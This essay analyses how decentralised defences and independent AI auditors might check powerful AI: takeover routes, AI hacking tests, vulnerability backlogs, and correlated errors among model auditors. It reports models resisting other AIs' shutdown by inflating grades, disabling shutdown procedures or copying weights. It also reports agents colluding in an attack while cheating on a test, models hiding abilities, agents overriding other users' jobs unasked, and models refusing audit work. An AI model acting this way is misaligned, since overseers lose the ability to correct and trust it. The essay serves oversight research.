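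Buterin considers three ways an AI might take over the world: releasing a plague, persuading people to trust it or distrust each other, and hacking their computers. He wants defences against all three, but the criticism he found most compelling is that powerful AI may arrive before the defences are ready. To gain time, he would make people legally liable for harm, perhaps including the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If that weren't enough, he would have industrial AI chips stop working unless three international bodies all approved their use every week. By withholding approval, any one of these bodies could cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

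This switch would restrain the leader more directly than anything else in the programme, but it would also give a few central bodies a great deal of power. Home devices would be exempt. If they could supply 0.6 million H100-equivalents, as in the estimate for Rosedale's Angels, a 99% cut would leave the data centres slightly behind them, with about 0.42 million. A 90% cut would leave the data centres with seven times as much as the home devices.

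### When one cheap weapon is enough

The online essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* calls d/acc unviable. It argues that advanced AI could make extremely destructive weapons cheap, and that the cost of training such AI keeps falling. Defenders would then have to stop every such weapon, because attackers would need only one to work. Attackers could release two diseases at once, or avoid missile defences by hiding a bomb in a shipping container. The essay concludes that a central authority, probably the United States and China together, must control the most dangerous AI before it spreads.

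If ten million people could make such a weapon and one in a million of them tried each year, there would be ten attempts a year. Defences that stopped 99% of attempts would let one through every ten years on average. If a hundred million people could make it, the defences would have to stop 99.9% to keep the same rate. One success per decade might be tolerable for a weapon that kills a hundred people, but not for one that could kill everyone.

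A reader replied that a monopoly would be worse, because many powerful people enjoy dominating others. The reader argued that ordinary people gained political influence once firearms let a peasant kill a knight, so the weak need cheap weapons to threaten the strong. But threats only deter an enemy who can be identified and has something to lose, so they wouldn't stop an anonymous terrorist. A weapon that spreads by itself would also kill the people it was meant to protect.

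Buterin also thinks that where attack is easy, someone may pose as a protector and stay in charge permanently. He disagrees with the essay mainly about whether defence can become easy enough, and the answer differs for disease, persuasion and hacking.

### Disease

Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Most buildings filter their air, and pocket testers beep when they detect the virus. Enough people wear masks and stay at home when infected that the outbreak dies out within two months.

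The arithmetic is plausible. Suppose each infected person would infect two others with the filters running. If 60% of people follow the advice, and this reduces the spread through them by 90%, each infected person infects 2 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.92 others, so the outbreak shrinks. Defenders don't need to know who made the virus or have an AI as good as the attacker's. The same filters would work against two airborne diseases at once, although each would need its own vaccine.

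But an attacker could choose a more contagious disease. If each person would otherwise infect four others, the same measures reduce that only to 1.84, so the outbreak still grows. The essay also mentions mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Existing medicines and immune systems might not stop them. A local AI system could warn its neighbourhood about an outbreak, but most of the protection would come from filters, masks and medicines that people had prepared beforehand.

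Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing hazardous material from the data before training. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, assessed this method for open-weight models that work with proteins. AISI found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning, so somebody who had the missing data might be able to restore the dangerous ability.

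### Persuasion

Buterin's *d/acc* includes Community Notes among its examples of defences against manipulation. This system lets users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful, so one political camp can't easily get a note published on its own. Users don't need an AI as persuasive as the attacker's, but X runs the system and could change it or switch it off. Community Notes also can't correct what a chatbot tells somebody in private.

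A company that wanted to change its users' minds about a new tax could have its chatbot argue the case openly, or slip a slanted remark into its answers whenever the tax came up. Arguing openly would probably change more minds, because an occasional remark gives people much less to think about than a full argument does.

The open approach is also easier to notice. Someone who realises that a chatbot is trying to persuade them can end the conversation or ask another model for the opposing case. A small local assistant could help by pointing out the sales pitch and suggesting that the user wait a day before donating, and it wouldn't need to debate better than the attacker's model. A hidden slant would be harder for the user or the assistant to catch. A provider could also apply it to many subjects for hundreds of millions of people, so even a small effect on each person could matter.

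### Six months to prepare

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a reason not to panic about dangerous open-weight models: the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead for several years. If developers can make the closed models safe, people will have about six months to prepare for the next open ones, with warnings and help from the closed models. He expects defenders to keep the advantage afterwards.

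Alexander worries more about criminals than about a takeover by open models, but he thinks governments will act after the first serious incident. He expects AI to make attacks with biological weapons twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so a small attack would probably come first as a warning. He concedes that such attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so there may be no small attack before a much deadlier one.

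The argument depends on developers making closed models safe, which Alexander says nobody currently knows how to do. It also assumes that closed models keep their lead over open ones. AISI measured a similar lead in hacking skills but warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from a British defence think tank, reports that most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models, though their developers can at least monitor customers and cut them off.

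Alexander's argument applies to attacks by small actors, but not to attacks by the leader itself. If a company or government used the best model to attack others, it would have a six-month lead during which none of them could run anything comparable. The attacker would also own the closed models that were supposed to warn everyone else.

### Breaking into a hardened network

Recent tests show how much a lead of a few months can matter in hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended test network that AISI had built, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI also spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder network with no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would beat it.

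On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved a cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

The conditions were easier than in a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of the network's protections, and no security team was watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though they had no passwords. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre doesn't treat the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thinks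 the newest models could perhaps compromise some British company networks unaided, and it expects open models with comparable skills during 2027.

The low price makes it harder for small organisations to assume they are too unimportant to attack. If attacks on real networks cost the same, somebody could try to break into 10,000 clinics for about $1.7 million.

However, defenders can buy the same skills. When AISI used frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform, one model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data. The attack combined five steps that a routine review would probably have missed, and finding it cost less than £150. An organisation that finds such a weakness before an attacker does can fix it, if it has people who can make the repair.

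### Repairs take longer than discoveries

In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif used an AI model to help find two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. PHP's developers planned a coordinated release of the fixes, but the details leaked two days early. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reports that the developers rushed the fixes out on 21 October and that attackers were trying to exploit the flaws within hours. London's Metropolitan Police and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution.

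More warning might not have helped much. PHP's developers had known about the underlying problem for two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The team has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, and 73% of PHP installations were running versions it no longer supported. Most website owners who haven't updated their software for years probably won't start because of a six-month warning.

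Even so, three weeks after the release, attackers had made millions of attempts, but only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed. To take control of a server, an attacker had to know its exact version of PHP and get past a protection that rearranges the server's memory. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) describes the first confirmed victims, firewalls running outdated software. In one case, the owner had left a management page open to the internet.

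Ordinary precautions therefore seem to have protected most sites, though some break-ins may have gone unnoticed. Many small sites also had help from Cloudflare, which filters traffic for its customers. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that Cloudflare blocked the known attacks for all its customers, including those who paid nothing. This protection is valuable, but it leaves customers dependent on another large company. Less than a month later, PHP's developers had to fix more flaws, some as dangerous as the first two (Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws* (2026)).

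Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners use Mythos to find flaws, also shows the shortage of people to repair software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 suspected flaws in Anthropic's public records by 2 November, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The records gained only 15 fixes in eight weeks, and at that pace fixing the remaining reported flaws would take about 49 years.

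Those figures probably make the problem look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that the records cover only open-source software and leave out what companies such as Microsoft fix in their own products. Some reports are also wrong. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 and found that 19 described no vulnerability. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found evidence of exploitation for only two.

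Defenders with enough staff can keep up. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found in one version of Firefox, but some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026) reports that the NCSC also expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI defence.

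A backlog of unfixed flaws would be especially useful to a hostile company or government with the strongest model. Anthropic reports the flaws it finds, but an attacker could keep its own secret. Small defenders would then have to find the same flaws with weaker models.

### What a small defender can hold

A mathematical proof can protect software even from an attacker who is much better than the defender at finding flaws. Unlike testing, which tries a limited number of inputs, a proof can show that a certain kind of failure is impossible for every input it covers. Such proofs have long been too expensive for most projects. The proof for seL4, the secure operating-system core that Duettmann admires, was part of a verification effort that took 20 person-years.

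AI could make it easier to produce mathematical proofs that software behaves as specified. Buterin lists formal verification, the use of such proofs, among the technologies that are improving enough to make much better security possible. These proofs could let a weak actor safely use a strong model's work. If a strong model wrote a proof for a program that a clinic used, the clinic could check each step on a laptop with a small, simple checker, without trusting the model or its owner.

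A proof covers only a particular property under stated conditions. For instance, it might show that a program can't crash with a memory error as long as its input stays below a set size. That proof would not protect against a stolen password or a badly configured router like the one in AISI's test.

A clinic could reduce those remaining risks by keeping its local model and patient records on a machine that nobody can reach from the internet. For the few programs that must be online, it could use formally verified software where possible and install fixes for the rest within hours, as the NCSC advises. It would also need backups that an intruder couldn't delete. These measures might protect a small, simple system from a much stronger attacker, but they would be hard to apply to an ordinary office network with old software and dozens of users. A disconnected machine also can't warn other members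 of a coalition or receive their warnings.

The clinic would probably still need a strong model to find flaws in its other software and write the fixes. Unlike a proof, a fix can be hard to check, and a hostile provider could hide a new flaw in it. If the output of the provider's model indicated that the software was safe, the clinic could not easily tell whether a flaw had been left out.

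## Are the small systems independent enough to audit the large ones?

A clinic that can't tell whether its provider's software fix hides a new flaw could ask several other AI systems to look for one. But using several is no better than using one if they all miss the same flaw.

### What an auditor can see

Anyone with an account can test a model's outputs. An auditor can look for bias in a hiring model by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. Many small auditors have an advantage over one large one because a provider may treat some customers worse than others. If a provider degrades its answers for 1% of customers, a single account will probably be unaffected, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred unconnected accounts will be affected (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63).

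Auditors can also measure a system's effects without its owner's help. A small team from West Virginia University drove Volkswagen diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, and reported in 2014 that one car emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The cars passed official tests because their software recognised the test conditions and cut the emissions. The team could measure the pollution but couldn't establish its cause, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating only in 2015, after American regulators refused to approve its next diesel models. Effects can also take a long time to appear, and Chin and colleagues list late and coarse signals among the ways that sensing fails. A small bias in hiring, for example, may show up only after thousands of decisions.

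Auditors usually need internal records, such as logs of what a model did, to find the cause of a problem. They depend on the model's owner or a court for access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes such access after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another. OpenAI decided which dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report.

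Three people couldn't read all that, so they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have AI agents analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR found that the analysing agents often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose records they were reading. METR didn't catch them lying, but it couldn't rule that out.

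Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI auditors on records that people had already labelled. With 5% of clean records wrongly flagged, the best auditors caught nearly all the cheating on tests and about 80% of the cases in which a model hid its abilities. Such auditors are less useful when misconduct is rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 records contain misconduct. An auditor that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 80 records with misconduct and 4,995 without, so people will have to check about 63 records for every real case. Hall and Thompson consider such auditors extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not for catching nearly every instance.

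### Ten auditors or one

Suppose ten auditors each miss a fault with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, all ten miss it with probability 0.2^10, or about once in ten million cases. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that a shared cause, such as a gap in the data they all learned from, decides the result for all of them at once. The probability that all ten miss the fault is then:

P = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2^10 ≈ 0.06

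Ten auditors are still better than one, which would miss the fault in 20% of cases. But a thousand auditors with the same shared cause would miss it in 6% of cases, just as ten would. Adding one unrelated auditor to the ten would help more than adding 990 more of the same kind. Even if it missed half of all faults, it would cut the 6% to 3%.

The calculation assumes that faults arise by accident. A dishonest company that knows which open-weight models the auditors use can download them and try different ways of hiding a fault until all ten miss it. If each attempt has a separate 6% chance of success, the company needs about 17 attempts on average, compared with about ten million if the auditors' errors are independent. Auditors could make this harder by keeping their choice of models secret or fine-tuning the models privately.

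Independence also makes it more likely that at least one auditor will raise a false alarm. If each of ten independent auditors does so in 5% of innocent cases, at least one will do so in 40% of those cases. The auditors could agree to report a fault only when most of them see it, but then a mistake that most of them share would decide the outcome.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Random guesses among three wrong answers would match a third of the time, but across 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%. In a larger set of 349 models, it was 42%, against 13% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them.

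They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview (0.75^20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable, since every firm had the same job description. But an applicant whom one model rejects unfairly is likely to be rejected unfairly by others too, and an auditor using another of these models might not notice.

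Good models agree a lot because they are both usually right, so researchers have to separate that from shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure of this form:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right will agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the models' confidence and counts different wrong answers as disagreement. Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models, comparing those of similar ability from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

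Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked how many independent judges a panel of models is worth. The standard formula is:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. ρ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. That rate is close to the 6% in the example above, but many of the pairs are ambiguous,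 so a model that disagreed with most people was not necessarily mistaken.

Newer models don't seem to be more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to the same question. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

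The same experiment contains the best evidence for using small models as auditors. The errors of small open-weight models correlated at only 0.07 with those of the leading models. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. However, the small models were right only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The mixed panel's majority vote was right in 91.5% of cases, slightly better than the six leading models' 90% but worse than the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved together. Small models may therefore be more useful for flagging cases to recheck than for voting on the answer.

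All these figures depend on what one would expect from independent models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) notes that two models can agree more than a simple calculation predicts just because some questions are easy and others hard. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, but independent forecasters' errors would also correlate, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Difficulty probably doesn't explain most of the other results, though. Kohli found that it accounted for only 7 to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges on the sentence task. On Hossain and colleagues' main test, adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the correlation between leading models.

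### What the small systems share

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) discusses the "component sharing hypothesis", which predicts that systems built on the same model or data will fail together. If a hundred hospitals each fine-tune the same open-weight model, all their models may have the same hidden fault. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same company or underlying architecture did make more similar mistakes. But one of the closest matches was between a Google model and one from a company called Writer, which had no publicly stated link. The two models chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. A coalition therefore can't judge whether its auditors are independent by the names of the companies that made them.

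Distillation, the cheapest way to build a capable auditor, may also make auditors less independent. When a small developer trains its model on a large model's answers, the small model can pick up the large model's gaps as well as its abilities. If those answers never mention a certain kind of software flaw, the small model can't learn from them how to find it. The auditor could then miss the same flaws as the large model it is supposed to check.

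Auditors that rent a provider's model also need that provider's cooperation. Hall and Thompson asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 to review the records, and both models refused. Different instructions might have worked, and there is no sign that Anthropic was trying to prevent audits. But a provider that wanted to prevent them could train its models to refuse.

Auditors with separately trained models can still fail together if they use the same cloud company, chips or software. One faulty software update could disable every auditor that installs it. The Decentralization Research Center argues that alternatives to concentrated AI don't have to match the strongest models, but they need chips, and large buyers can outbid them.

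A few manufacturers make most of the memory chips for both phones and AI servers. In 2026, orders for AI data centres made memory scarce, so phone prices rose and phone makers shipped fewer phones. If phone makers respond to high memory prices by putting less memory in cheap phones, those phones will be able to run only weaker models, whether or not AI companies intended to harm local AI.

### Many participants with one owner

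A large actor can also create its own auditors and pass them off as independent. In 2017 the FCC invited public comments on its plan to repeal rules that required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them, often using real people's names without their consent. AI agents could make such a campaign more convincing, because each fake participant could write in its own style and answer questions.

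Networks that let anyone join often base influence on what people own, so that nobody gains influence by opening many accounts. Bittensor, the cryptocurrency network that Lidin and colleagues used to reward contributors to their 72-billion-parameter model, works this way. Participants called validators score the AI services that others provide, and these scores determine who gets paid. A validator's influence grows with its stake, which is the amount of the network's currency that it and its backers have committed. Splitting 100 coins among fifty accounts therefore adds no influence.

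Weighting votes by stake gives a rich participant more power than a poor one. Suppose one member holds 40% of the stake and sixty others hold 1% each. If each member had one vote, the sixty would win unless the large member created sixty more accounts. If votes are weighted by stake, the large member wins whenever fewer than forty of the others vote against it. Its share can also grow, because small members may have to sell their rewards to pay for electricity while the large one keeps its own.

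Computing power can concentrate in the same way. In June 2014 GHash.IO, a group of Bitcoin users who pooled their machines, briefly supplied more than half of the network's computing power, enough to block other people's transactions. Members began to leave, and the pool promised to stay below 40%. Members noticed the concentration because the pool operated under one name, but an owner who secretly controlled several pools would have been much harder to detect.

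A network can also have a central authority that users rarely notice. In July 2024 thieves stole about $8 million worth of Bittensor's currency after somebody uploaded a malicious version of its software to the site where users normally downloaded it. The foundation behind Bittensor then halted ordinary transactions. This protected users, but a government could have tried to stop the network by ordering this one organisation to do the same.

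### Do AI systems protect one another?

Even auditors with separate owners might be lenient toward the system they are examining. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) put eight models in situations where doing their job would lead to another AI's shutdown. In one test, described in *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a model had to grade another AI's work under a company policy that any AI with a low score would be shut down. The work deserved a low score, but models sometimes raised it. Without being told to, all eight models protected other AIs in at least some tests, and some disabled the shutdown procedure or tried to copy the other AI's weights to safety. The rate of such behaviour reached 99% in some conditions.

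A later replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, found the same tendency in five of the models, though for one of them the rates differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It also tested cases where a human employee would lose their job. Models protected people about as much as they protected AIs, so this doesn't look like loyalty to other AIs. It is still a problem for auditing, because an auditor that avoids causing harm may hide the faults whose disclosure would have the worst consequences. Within one family of models, the smaller ones generally showed more of this behaviour, which is a concern for using small models as auditors. Auditors' owners could try not telling them what would follow from a bad score.

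Cassel and Azarbal (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for models from their own family than for others. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that they rated actions they had just taken too favourably, but that this bias was much weaker or absent when they rated someone else's. A company's model is therefore a poor choice to audit itself. An auditor from another company may not be impartial either, since Goel and colleagues found that models gave higher marks to others that made similar mistakes, even after allowing for accuracy.

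The Hugging Face attack raises the more serious possibility of active cooperation. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and about 700 joined the attack. They shared an interest in cheating on the same test, and Cassel and Azarbal caution that nobody knows whether concern for one another played a part. An auditor would normally share no such interest with the system it examines, but it would still be sensible to prevent the two from exchanging messages.

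### Making auditors more independent

A coalition can measure how independent its auditors are by giving them cases with known faults. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes before relying on a panel's vote. The coalition could then replace some of the auditors that miss the same faults. This test takes few resources, but it can't reveal a blind spot shared by the people who choose the examples.

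Public institutions could train separate models, as Switzerland has done with Apertus. In principle, these needn't be less accurate. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites work showing that equally accurate models can reach different conclusions about the same person. But small changes to the training aren't enough. Hossain and colleagues found that two models that differed only in the random numbers used in training had more similar errors than the average pair of different models they tested. Public models would probably also need to learn from different data, such as court records or national archives, and not from the answers of the models they will audit.

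Repeatable computation would help auditors check that a provider ran the model it claimed. Two runs of the same request can differ because models choose words partly at random and different chips round numbers differently. If the provider makes both repeatable, anyone with the weights can rerun a request and compare the results. If a provider secretly altered 2% of its answers, rerunning 200 answers chosen at random would have a 98% chance of catching at least one altered answer (1 − 0.98^200). To check a centralised model this way, someone outside the company would need access to its weights. The method would also show only that the provider used the declared model, not that the model is fair.

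To keep out fake participants, a network could ask members for a passport or make them register in person. That would also give a hostile government a list of people to threaten. Cryptography can let members prove that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one, but whoever issues the credentials could still refuse critics or create false members. And ten real people may all use the same model, so the network would also have to check that their models are independent.

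None of these measures gives an auditor the right to see internal records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. When companies grant such access voluntarily, auditors have a reason to be lenient. METR acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

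A law could guarantee access to the records, perhaps for government systems like those Evans and colleagues propose. But a government that chose all the auditors could leave out any that might embarrass it. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* for many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one. For audits, that could mean courts, universities and consumer groups each appoint some of the auditors, who all have the same right to see the records.

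## Would a balance among AI systems keep people in charge?

People could still lose their influence even if the audits work, the coalitions hold together and no company, government or AI system dominates the rest. A balance of power protects the parties that have power. If those are mostly AI systems, ordinary people might have as little influence as peasants living between evenly matched kings. They could have even less, because kings needed peasants to grow food and fight, and AI systems might not need people for such work.

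### Tang and plex on competition

Audrey Tang, who proposes the local stewards called kami, discussed this problem with someone who goes by plex online and has worked in AI safety for about a decade. They considered Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superhuman AIs called Minds run huge spaceships and look after the people on board. Plex thinks this works only because the Minds share values and would unite against any Mind that turned cruel. If they competed for power instead, Minds that used fewer resources on their passengers would have more left to compete with, and would eventually win. If a rule required every ship to carry 100,000 people, the Minds would meet it with as few resources as possible. Tang compared this to someone who has to keep a garden and fills it with plastic plants.

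The caring systems would lose ground faster if the cost of looking after people grew with the economy. Suppose two systems start with equal resources and earn 20% a year on what they own, but one spends a tenth of its earnings on people. Its share of the total falls from 50% to 46% after ten years and 30% after fifty. If they earned 100% a year, it would reach 30% in about sixteen years. But if the caring system spends the same amount every year, because people need only so much food and housing, its share never falls below 47%. Competition might therefore leave room for people who accept a fixed standard of living, as long as nobody takes what they have.

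Plex also doubts that kami would stay within their limits. A capable system with some say over its own development would tend to seek more influence, and owners would earn more by loosening the limits, which they could do in small steps. Plex thinks it takes much more effort to find out how far an owner has gone than to hide it.

Tang hopes that bounded systems will prove the better investment and that building unbounded ones will come to seem irresponsible, like making Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. Plex replied that good replacements for Freon cost companies little, and that nobody has held back a technology of anything like AI's economic and strategic importance. Tang answered that the replacements weren't ready when the Montreal Protocol set deadlines in 1987, and that the deadlines forced companies to develop alternatives they could sell at scale. Civic AI lists other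 ways to change companies' incentives without relying on their goodwill. For example, governments could buy only AI that outsiders can audit, or offer public services that private ones would have to beat.

The comparison with Freon is weakest on detection. Freon gases collect in the atmosphere, where any country can measure them. When emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, rose after 2012, scientists noticed and traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. An AI system that quietly exceeds its mandate leaves no such trace, though a very large data centre would be hard to hide.

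Tang would make harm more visible with public measures, such as a local display of how much a recommendation system is polarising its users. Plex expects this to help for a while, until AI systems become capable enough to keep the measures looking good while something unmeasured gets worse. Tang also thinks a steward can settle moral questions much more easily for one community than for all of humanity, and would have higher levels resolve conflicts between communities. Plex worries that every local decision could look good while the whole system went wrong.

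Tang and Plex agree that well-behaved systems need a shared way to punish those that cheat. Tang conceded that without one, whoever saved resources by neglecting the garden would take over. They disagree more about what should come first. Tang would start with communities and today's AI, then use the improved coordination to decide whether the next step is safe. Plex supports that work but still expects that people will need a general theory of alignment before building very capable agents.

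### When institutions stop needing people

People could lose influence without any AI system breaking a rule. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments funded by oil need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work, many governments could be in the same position. People who had lost their wages would also have less influence as customers.

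Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the economy, the state and culture would restrain one another. Influence from one can harm the others as easily as restrain them, as when tobacco companies used their profits to influence both laws and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one can also move it to another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state instead of employers, and the state no longer needs its citizens because its revenue comes from AI companies.

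Small AI systems could help keep people in charge if people owned them and earned money from the systems' work. That income would give people some independence from employers and the state. But it would last only as long as buyers wanted what the small systems produced, and a data centre could often do the same work more cheaply.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. People organise, strike and change their minds about a technology. They also act on what they expect, as in a bank run started by a rumour. He thinks the worst disruption may come from how people react when they expect very powerful AI, as well as from the AI itself. Such reactions make a smooth decline less likely, but resistance could still fail. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people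 have most leverage while employers and governments still need them, so early resistance would be much more effective than late resistance.

Andrew Critch had described a more extreme version in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells several stories in which humans go extinct without any single person or AI causing it. In one, companies hand over their management to AI and trade mostly with each other, until their factories have used up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. A "robust agent-agnostic process" continues regardless of which agents perform which part, so if one firm drops out for moral reasons, another takes its place.

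Paul Christiano objected that this sounds like ordinary misalignment. He argued that a company whose AI did what shareholders wanted could be just as automated and efficient, but would spend the proceeds on the shareholders. If oxygen were running out, its AI manager would warn the board. Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. A system that makes the right decision 99.99% of the time makes about a hundred wrong ones in a million. Meetings between the board and its AI would correct some of these errors, but they slow the company down. Boards would therefore cut meetings to keep up with rivals, while wishing that everyone would stop doing so.

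Christiano and Critch therefore differ mainly over whether the owners could reach an agreement. One reader suggested that AIs that served their owners well could help design more cooperative successors. That seems plausible if the owners ask early enough, but current agents are not very good at cooperating on behalf of different people.

### One agent each, or one for everybody

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving a whole group of users with a team of agents, one for each user. It tested five models in 77 scenarios where the users wanted different things and there wasn't enough for everyone. In one setting, researchers shared a budget for computing jobs. In another, programmers needed their fixes tested and merged before a deadline. In a third, patients urgently needed appointments at a fully booked clinic.

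The table gives results for two Claude models when the separate agents could send each other messages. The clinic figures cover cases where information about a patient arrived over several calls.

| Setting and measure | Opus 5: one shared agent | Opus 5: one agent each | Sonnet 5: one shared agent | Sonnet 5: one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
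| Software deadline: value of merged fixes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

When more agents shared the computing budget, fewer of them did anything. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually achieved more in total than runs without it. A group that judged its agents only by total output might therefore prefer the ones that override other people.

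In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged shared meals and trips, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The shared agent honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents. In runs where a team placed an order or booking, the agent that placed it had nearly always been sent the request, but the request arrived in time in only 47 to 67% of those runs.

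Simple common procedures helped a lot. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs of the meal and trip tasks, 46% succeeded with no changes, and 73% succeeded when the software blocked any order until the agent had read its messages. In the clinic task, clearer instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3% across all cases, compared with 84.3% for a shared agent without those instructions. In the computing budget task, teams of four and eight beat the shared agent once they had a leader told to put the most valuable jobs first.

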